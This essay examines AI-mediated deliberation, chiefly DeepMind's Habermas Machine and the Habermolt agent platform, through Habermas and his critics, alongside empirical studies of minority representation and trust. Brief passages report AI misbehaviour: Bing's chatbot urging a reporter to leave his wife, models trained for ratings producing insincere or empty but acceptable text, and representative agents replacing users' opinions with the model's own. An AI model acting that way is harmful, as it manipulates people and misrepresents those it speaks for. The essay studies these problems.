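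To meet these objections, a forum would have to show that people of unequal status can influence it equally, which takes more than equal speaking time. Habermas conceded much of Fraser's case in a 1992 essay, agreeing that the exclusion of women had shaped the bourgeois public sphere from the start. He added that the labour and women's movements had used its promise of openness to attack it from within. This is the best general reply his side has, because a debate that claims to hear everyone gives excluded people grounds for complaint that a debate that openly excluded them would not. In *Between Facts and Norms* he used Fraser's example of domestic violence, which most people had considered a private matter until feminists forced it into public debate.

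Habermas's reply to Young is less complete. The rules he took from Alexy cover needs and attitudes as well as assertions, and he thought social problems first become visible in people's own lives. Benhabib, in a 1996 essay, accepted that stories and rhetoric belong in everyday communication but denied that they could be the language of legislation, because citizens must be able to examine the reasons for a law. Suppose a sixteen-year-old tells Lena and Karl's group that her employer cut her hours without notice, and that no politician answered her letters because she has no vote. Her story contains an argument, but someone has to draw it out, and Young worries about who does this and what gets lost.

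The Habermas Machine removes some of the disadvantages these critics describe, since nobody can interrupt and no foreman emerges. But participants in the 2024 trials had to make their case in 10 to 200 written words and then rate the statements partly for the quality of their argument, which favours people who write well. Because they never met, they also had no counterpublic. A sixteen-year-old who wrote about her working hours could not learn that a girl in another group had the same trouble. Organisers could let teenagers work out a position together before joining a mixed group, but the trials did not include this step.

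### Citizens' panels and mass politics

Alvaro Oleart and Nicolás Palomo Hernández (2025) extend Mouffe's argument to AI. They mainly fault minipublics for treating citizens as individuals, cut off from parties, unions and social movements, and for replacing political conflict with a search for recommendations. People who want to improve minipublics with AI see the problems as cost, speed and size. Oleart and Palomo Hernández expect them to produce larger, cheaper minipublics with the same faults, using tools owned by a technology company.

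Their evidence comes from the European Commission's citizens' panels of 2023, some of which they observed. At the panel on virtual worlds, an artist appeared as an avatar and presented virtual reality as a place where people can be truly equal. The organisers gave participants headsets for a later session in a virtual Commission building, but people talked almost entirely by ordinary video call, and the equipment was an extra obstacle for older participants. The panel's final recommendations called for close cooperation with the private sector. At another panel, on studying and training abroad, organisers used the image generator DALL-E to make portraits of invented people the policy might help. Several were women of colour, a group mostly missing from the panel.

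The portraits illustrate Fraser's point well, because organisers were asking participants to imagine people who could have been invited. The way proposals were compiled bears more directly on the Habermas Machine. Facilitators summarised and sorted what participants said, and the organisers then merged the groups' proposals into the list on which the panel voted. Whoever does that work has considerable power over the result, and the machine would do it automatically. But neither panel used the machine, and there was no similar panel without the technology for comparison. The business-friendly recommendations may owe more to the Commission's brief than to the headsets.

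The two authors also object to how the designers chose the trial questions. An LLM generated them from a few examples to find potentially divisive issues, and the researchers vetted the list. Drawing on Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, the authors argue that a model trained on past disputes will suggest issues that have divided people before and miss those on which everyone agrees but perhaps should not. This is a concrete example of hegemony in Mouffe's sense, and organisers could reduce the problem by letting participants choose the questions.

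Others have reached similar conclusions about minipublics that don't use AI. Jannik Schritt's ethnographic account, *The Futures of Deliberative Democracy* (2025), describes them as producing agreed recommendations that can pass for the people's voice and lend legitimacy to decisions elites have already made. Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han, in *AI and Democratic Publics*, compare a minipublic to a compressed file that has lost some of the original. An AI summary of a minipublic would compress it again. To show that minipublics weaken mass politics, Oleart and Palomo Hernández would still need evidence that minipublics draw people or attention away from parties and unions. Parties and unions also ignore sixteen-year-olds, in their own ways.

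The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik raised a different doubt in *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024), a commentary in the issue of Science that carried the Habermas Machine trials. They discussed the trials alongside a study of how citizens in several countries understand democracy and another of ways to reduce hostility between American partisans. All three studies examine individuals. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Critical mass*, reports their argument that anyone who wants to stop democracies from eroding must pay as much attention to institutions, voting rules and elite behaviour. Ball adds that the methods that reduced partisan hostility did not necessarily reduce support for political violence or undemocratic practices. The commentary does not dispute the machine's results, but it limits what anyone can infer from them. Common ground between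 Lena and Karl will make little difference if a governing party rewrites the electoral law to stay in power.

### Settled disagreement

The designers anticipated the objection to consensus. Tessler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". Their 2026 paper suggests that a statement could take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and cites Mouffe on the value of recognising legitimate differences. Such a statement would give a later debate or vote a clear agenda. If Lena and Karl agreed that sixteen-year-olds who work deserve some political say, but disagreed about whether it should be a vote, they would have made progress without either having to give in.

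This is a good answer for a machine that writes such statements. But the 2026 paper describes the statements in the 2024 trials as declarations of shared values, of the form "We believe ABC". A statement that records a disagreement gets no special credit from the selection method and wins only if participants prefer it to one that glosses over the disagreement. The machine could produce settled disagreement, but its designers did not train it to do so.

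The trials' surveys fit either reading. In 60.3% of rounds, participants reported that their view had not changed, and in 30.1% that it had moved closer to the group's. Yet in 66.6% of rounds they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of their current view. Some may have valued a fair account of the whole dispute, while others may have endorsed wording vague enough to suit anyone. Researchers could separate these cases by asking people on each side to write down what they still disagree about. If both sides gave the same answer, the disagreement would be settled in the designers' sense.

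Developers can also design tools to bring out disagreement from the start. *Habermolt*, which aims at one shared position that a group can act on, contrasts its approach with Pol.is, a platform that shows users where opinion divides. A housing association that must adopt a rule needs a single text, but a parliament that wants to know what people think about the voting age would learn more from seeing where they disagree. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) favours AI deliberation but recommends that models support constructive disagreement instead of "premature consensus", so some people who build such tools now share the critics' concern.

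### Do AI summaries drop minority views?

Mouffe's claim that consensus always excludes someone is too general to test, but researchers can test whether a given system leaves people out. The evidence is mixed on whether the machine's statements do. In the text analysis, the statements gave minority opinions at least their proportional weight. But 155 outside raters who compared them with human mediators' statements found the machine's better at capturing the majority's view and no different at including the minority's. Majorities also grew more often than minorities, in 29–32% of rounds compared with 20–26%.

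*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports the largest test of other models, comparing 18 LLMs' summaries of opinions on tariffs and AI. The researchers trained a smaller model on human ratings to score, from 0 to 1, how well each summary of 1,000 opinions represented each opinion. They identified minorities by asking people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans and, separately, by using software to pick out opinions with unusual content. The table shows how much lower the minorities' scores were.

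| Who counted as a minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought most Americans held a different opinion | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| People whose opinions were unusual in content | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |

Randomly chosen groups of the same size as the unusual one showed a gap of 0.001 to 0.002, so the unusual group's small size does not explain the result. A gap of 0.08 is large for this measure, on which the best and worst models differ by at most about 0.1. Of the people who either wrote unusual content or felt in a minority, fewer than one in ten did both. For example, one person with unusual content used AI to help brew kombucha and did not feel in a minority at all. People who did feel in a minority often wrote hesitantly, with statements such as that they were not sure and that more data was needed. This fits Young's account of tentative speakers,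 but another possible explanation is that vague opinions are hard to represent, and the scoring model may rate any summary of them lower. The scoring model's ratings correlated moderately with human ratings (about 0.48), so the direction of the bias is more certain than its size.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* also says this study showed that the order of the opinions affects the summaries, but the study found no meaningful effect of order.

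Voting among candidate statements, as in the Habermas Machine, can't add a view that no candidate contains. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* points out that the machine pursues fairness when people vote on statements but has no explicitly fair method of writing them. The designers accept this. In 2024 they prevented exact duplicates but did nothing else to make the candidates diverse. To show a risk in the voting itself, Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral ones as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method selects it. Their proposed minority veto would block the insult, but it would not put the minority's own view into the text.

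### Stories, anger and how to count them

A summary can include someone's opinion but lose the way they expressed it. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compared news articles with summaries of them by three AI browsers. The summaries toned down anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it, and introduced anger in only 2.3% of those that had none. They toned down fear less often, in 21.2% of the articles that expressed it. News readers may welcome this. If a model does the same to citizens' opinions, which the study did not test, a group statement might report that some members have concerns about working hours when one of them was furious.

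Some advocates want models to do this translation deliberately. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) proposes that LLMs turn personal or emotional stories into structured arguments, because deliberative forums "often privilege formal reasoning". A teenager whose letters went unanswered might get a reply if a model rewrote them as a policy submission, which would be a real gain for her. But Young wanted the forum's members to learn to listen, and they would not have to if a model adapted what speakers say to suit them.

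Most research on AI in online discussions still follows the older ideal. *AI and Deliberation*, by Friess, Weinmann and Warné, reviewed 171 articles and found that most aim to make discussion more rational or more civil, for instance by detecting arguments or hate speech. This may be partly because software can identify an insult more easily than the point of a story.

That obstacle is getting smaller. In October 2026, Patrick Frey, Smita Bhattacharya, Gregor Wiedemann and Cornelius Puschmann published *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, which treats emotion and storytelling as parts of deliberation alongside rationality and civility. They tested several open-weight LLMs, chose the one with the best balance of accuracy, size and efficiency, and used it to classify 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on X. They report that LLMs can identify the newer categories reliably,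 even though these are rare in the data and depend on context.

Public speakers mostly wrote civil, rational and constructive comments that appealed to the common good. Other users were ruder and expressed more negative emotion, but they also joked more and replied more to one another. Anyone scoring only rationality and civility would rank the public speakers as better deliberators and overlook the other users' greater engagement. Young and Sanders described this distortion, but the comparison is between public figures and everyone else, so it cannot show whether poorer or less educated people rely more on stories.

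A classifier can detect that a comment tells a story, but not whether anyone took the story seriously. Developers of AI mediators could still run one on participants' opinions and on the resulting group statements, to see how often participants tell stories but the statement contains only arguments.

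## Whether agreement drafted by a machine is deliberation, and what this means for aligning AI

Lena and Karl could both endorse a group statement about the voting age without ever speaking to each other. Several critics of the Habermas Machine deny that this is deliberation, and Habermas objected to the use of his name.

### The dispute over the name

The 2024 *Science* paper explains the machine's name in one sentence, saying that Habermas proposed that "agreement will emerge in the public sphere" when rational people deliberate under idealised conditions. It cites the first volume of *The Theory of Communicative Action* without a page number. According to the post *AI system named "Habermas Machine"*, Habermas makes no such statement in that book or any other. The post suggests that the researchers may never have consulted his work directly.

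The sentence has some basis in what Habermas thought people must assume when they argue. But the paper turns this assumption into a prediction and applies it to the public sphere, where he expected disagreement to continue.

On 16 April 2025, six months after the paper appeared, the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that Habermas had distanced himself from the project, in an article also available in English as "Habermas vs. Google. Not in His Name". According to the Habermas-Rawls blog's *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), he said that his name was apparently being used for promotion and that the researchers had misunderstood his theory. DeepMind had used the name without his approval. It replied that it had "no intention of using the name Habermas" for any project or service in future. The European Cultural Foundation's *The Public Thinker and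 the Private Platform* (2025) treats the episode mainly as a matter of consent, and as a reason for Europe to shape its own digital spaces.

Tessler and colleagues kept the name in their 2026 paper, which they had first presented at Columbia University a few days before the newspaper's report. They describe Habermas more cautiously there, as a theorist who emphasised the importance of communication in reaching mutual understanding and consensus. This description is closer to what he wrote, but it makes the name harder to justify, because people who use the machine do not communicate with one another.

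### Agreement as an assumption and as a target

It makes sense for Lena to argue with Karl only if she assumes that good reasons could persuade him. In this sense, speakers presuppose that agreement is possible. A developer who trains a model to write statements that people will accept treats agreement as a target instead. The model can meet that target without giving good reasons, because an empty statement may win more acceptance than a good argument. Neither Lena nor Karl would object to "Young people's views matter", but it doesn't help settle whether sixteen-year-olds should vote.

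Palomo Hernández draws this distinction from Habermas's work, with help from the political theorist Patchen Markell. Speakers have to be open to agreement, or they are only trying to impose a view, but a discussion that ends in disagreement has not failed. He objects that the machine's designers count it as failing whenever it does not produce agreement. The moral philosopher Alessandro Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what sort of agreement a consensus generator produces, and how inclusive and rational that agreement is.

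Habermas's discourse principle (D) requires that everyone affected by a norm could agree to it as participants in discourse. If all five people in a group rate a statement highly, that is good evidence that they could agree to it, but much weaker evidence that they would still agree after defending their views against someone who rejected them.

There is some evidence that a statement can be widely acceptable but lack substance. *Habermolt* is a platform on which AI representatives deliberate for people. Its developers compared ten ways of turning the opinions in a debate into one statement. Two LLMs judged how well each statement represented the participating agents, and rated from 1 to 5 how easily a policymaker could act on it. The platform's own elections produced the most representative statements, but these scored only 2.2 and 1.5 on the second measure. Statements from a model simply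 prompted to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

The judges disagreed about how large a trade-off this gain involved. The first judge preferred the specific statement to a plain baseline in 26% of comparisons, and preferred the election's winner to the same baseline in 62%. The second judge's figures were 87% and 93%, a small difference. Because the comparison used only ten debates and no human judges, it shows that the trade-off is possible but doesn't establish its size.

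Tessler and colleagues defend a modest idea of common ground, taken from linguistics, as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it. On this view, the machine's statements are proposals for people to criticise, revise, and approve or reject. This answers Palomo Hernández's further charge that the machine treats its final statement as closed to debate, because a group can still reopen the question. It does not answer the point about targets, because the machine still selects each proposal by predicting how acceptable people will find it.

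### Writing and ranking without having to answer

For each question, participants in the 2024 trials wrote twice and evaluated statements twice, always alone and in private. Palomo Hernández compares this to industrial division of labour, which splits a complex job into simple tasks. He also argues that the design takes people's preferences as given and searches for the statement that best satisfies them, whereas deliberation should help people work out what to want. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly describes the general theory as holding that collective decisions get their legitimacy from the quality of the reasoning behind them, not merely from adding up preferences.

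The trials count against part of this criticism. Participants changed their views, and people who only read each other's opinions did not converge in the same way, so the procedure did more than add up fixed preferences. Palomo Hernández attributes the changes to the machine, which he thinks imposes a statement it predicts people will find acceptable. But groups converged about as much when a human mediator's statement won, so the machine's predictions cannot fully explain the changes. His complaint that the designers have a utilitarian view of fairness also fits the 2022 system better than the Habermas Machine, which replaced average scores with an election.

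Reasons do pass between participants. If Lena writes that working teenagers pay tax and the group statement includes this, Karl can read her reason and criticise it, and the revised statement may reflect his criticism. But he can't ask Lena what she means and get a reply. On Habermas's account, anyone who makes a claim has a duty to defend it if challenged. Here the challenge goes to the machine, which changes the text, and Lena never has to defend what she wrote.

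This is the best reason for denying that the procedure is deliberation in Habermas's sense. It applies to caucus mediation in general, since a human mediator who carried drafts between Lena's room and Karl's would relieve them of the same duty. The objection would be much weaker if the machine's statement started a conversation between them instead of replacing one.

### Whether mutual respect needs direct contact

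In *Computation and Deliberation* (2024), published in Communications of the ACM, philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra asks readers to imagine people in isolated pods who make policy by interacting only with the Habermas Machine. He thinks calling this deliberation is a mistake. In his view, disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand each other's values, and mutual respect requires people to engage with one another directly. He also points out that the 2024 trials measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to trust or respect people on the other side.

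Sætra suggests that physical presence may be essential to deliberation, but Habermas's conditions don't require it, since people can question and answer each other by letter. Sætra's point about measurement is stronger, because two people can accept the same wording without thinking any better of each other.

Tessler and colleagues respond to the essay by conceding that caucus mediation limits trust, empathy and reciprocity, but they argue that people who never meet may speak more candidly because nobody will judge them. The loss may matter more when people are trying to end a conflict than when they are agreeing on the text of a document, although a policy can still fail later if its supporters distrust one another. Tessler and colleagues take encouragement from a study in which participants rated AI-moderated discussions on Stanford's Deliberative Polling platform as highly as human-moderated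 ones. Those participants talked to each other by video, so the study is not evidence that people can do without conversation.

The reflection trial that Haiwen Li, Manon Revel and colleagues reported in October 2026 is more useful here, because some participants prepared with a chatbot but all of them held the discussion themselves. Participants first spent seven minutes talking to the chatbot, answering fixed questions in writing on their own, or watching an unrelated video. They then discussed a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, in anonymous text chats of three people. Overall, the chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups, so 61.8% of them scored above the median video group. The gain was 0.38 standard deviations among groups with opposing views, with no clear gain among the rest.

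Just before the discussion, chatbot users reported slightly more empathy with opponents than people who had reflected alone. Solitary reflection had also left people with more extreme positions than the video had. After the discussion, the three groups were similar on most measures. The researchers suggest that the chatbot had already given people part of what a discussion offers. If so, Sætra is wrong that only direct contact between people can build understanding. But the trial also partly supports him, because people who had watched the video largely caught up once they talked to each other.

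The study's main weakness is its quality score. The score comes from the Discourse Quality Index, which is based on Habermas's discourse ethics and gives higher marks to speakers who justify their views and respect counterarguments. The researchers used the same model, Gemma 4 31B, as both chatbot and judge. They checked its scores against a second model and had people review 108 messages. Even so, participants may have learned a style of argument from the chatbot that the same model then scored highly.

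### Too much trust and too little

A statement can also win support because of what people believe about its author. In a May 2025 letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, the political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants may trust the machine because they think it objective, and that this may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as how statements are ranked and how the model is tuned. People made those choices, and different ones could have produced a different winning statement. If Karl accepts a statement because he thinks a computer has no stake in the voting age, he has been persuaded by something other than the better argument.

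Researchers could test this by showing people the same statement and varying only whether they attribute it to a human or a machine. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, did something similar with descriptions of deliberation tasks, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. They showed 1,850 people in Germany six tasks each, and randomly attributed three to AI and three to human moderators.

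| | Human moderators | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expected good deliberation | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Of those who had shown no interest in at least one AI-run task, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13% said they preferred dealing with people. The respondents only read descriptions, and some might change their minds after trying such a system. But the result matters for Habermas's condition that no one who could make a relevant contribution is excluded, since a forum open to everyone may still lose people because of how it is run.

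Cohen and Kugelberg may still be right about the people who take part, even though these figures suggest that most people do not start out with too much faith in AI. The gap was smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI or attributed human qualities to it, and such people are also more likely to volunteer. A forum could therefore put off sceptics while filling up with people who trust AI too readily.

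Tessler and colleagues worry mainly about distrust. They recommend explaining how the machine works, letting participants correct its predictions, and emphasising that it is consistent with democratic principles such as fairness. Explanation and correction would also help with the problem Cohen and Kugelberg describe, but emphasising fairness could make that problem worse if people accept the assurance without checking it.

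### LLMs as partners in discourse

Alignment researchers have also used ideals of conversation to set out how AI systems should talk. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's *In Conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's view that speakers cooperate by being truthful, relevant, clear and suitably informative. They argue that the right norms vary with the kind of conversation. Scientific discussion depends on evidence and democratic debate on civility and toleration, while storytelling permits statements that would be false elsewhere. Like Habermas, they look for standards within the practice of talking, but they arrive at them by philosophical analysis, whereas discourse ethics would have the people affected agree on them.

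An LLM could follow all these norms and still not be a partner in discourse. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* gives two reasons. LLMs learn from texts that people wrote for a purpose, but have no communicative purposes of their own. They also have no inherent concern for truth, because they learn how language works, not how the world is. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and he should leave his wife. The words had the form of a sincere declaration, but on this account the chatbot meant nothing by them.

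Of Habermas's three validity claims, this argument is weakest on truth, because models can now search the web and check what they write against sources. Sincerity is harder to establish. Karl can judge whether Lena means what she says by watching what she does, but developers train models to give answers that people rate highly, so a model's warm words are poor evidence that it means them. Rightness raises a different problem, because Habermas's universalisation principle (U) requires each person to consider how a norm would affect their own interests, and a voting age of 16 would change nothing for an LLM.

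An LLM can still contribute a good argument, because participants in discourse test claims by the reasons given for them, and a reason is no worse for having come from a machine. People can therefore use what an LLM writes, but its agreement does not help to make a norm valid. Likewise, if an LLM drafts a group statement that begins "We believe", the statement becomes Lena and Karl's claim only if they endorse it and are prepared to defend it.

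### Public input into AI

If an LLM's agreement cannot validate the norms it follows, people have to agree to those norms instead. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Democracy Levels framework, a scale for how much power a company or government hands over when it consults the public about AI.

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing: the company or government decides alone |
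| L1 | Makes recommendations, on a question the authority has chosen |
| L2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under set rules |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions, and starts automatically when a set condition arises |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to use democratic processes, under checks and balances |

Anthropic's 2023 Collective Constitutional AI project is an example of the lower end. A roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI system. Anthropic removed duplicates, edited the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. It later used one clause to train a model that it released. The public informed the decision, as at L1, but the company kept the power to make it. As a form of discourse, the project did well on inclusion within one country. But people can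 propose and rate principles without having to answer anyone's objections, just as they can when they rank group statements.

The levels measure power. Ovadya and colleagues assess the quality of the process separately, looking for six qualities that include deliberative reasoning and whether participants are representative and well informed. A binding vote with no discussion could therefore reach L3, and Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving more power to a poor process may commit an organisation to a bad decision.

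The framework also covers whether anyone has to act on the result, which the ideal speech situation leaves out. Habermas dealt with this in his political theory, where public opinion influences a parliament that can make binding law. An AI company has no parliament, so a perfectly conducted discussion at L1 may change nothing. The company also sets the question at that level, although Habermas's rules allow anyone to introduce any assertion. L5 comes closest to meeting this condition because the public also controls the procedure.

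### AI representatives

*Habermolt* widens participation the most, and gives up the most to do so. An AI agent interviews its user and keeps a memory file of the user's views. At intervals the user chooses, the agent joins new debates if the file seems to contain enough on the topic. When its developers described the platform in May 2026, it had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions across 140 debates. Through an agent, Lena could have a say in far more discussions than she has time to follow.

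It is less clear that the opinions her agent gave would be her own. The developers scored how similar the opinions within each debate were, with higher scores for more similar texts. Opinions that agents wrote from memory scored 0.745, while opinions based on an interview about the topic scored 0.649, though there were only 33 interview-based opinions. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Longer memory files did not make opinions more distinctive. The developers suspect that the model's own view of a topic replaces the information it has about the user. If they are right, agents that appear to give each person an equal voice are partly expressing the model's views, and people with unusual views lose the most.

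Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through the platform's own agents had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many had probably not looked, and Lena cannot vouch for words she has not read. Even when a user corrects the memory file, the agent's earlier contributions stay as they were unless the user finds and changes each one.

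The agents can read one another's opinions and propose statements, but they do not discuss them. Like the Habermas Machine, the platform therefore lacks an exchange of challenge and reply, and people no longer do the writing and ranking themselves. The developers acknowledge that deliberation should change people's preferences, not just combine them, and that they cannot yet tell whether *Habermolt* does so. A user might change her mind because she read the winning statement, or for reasons unrelated to the platform. Lena's and Karl's agents could also find common ground while Lena and Karl disagree as much as before.
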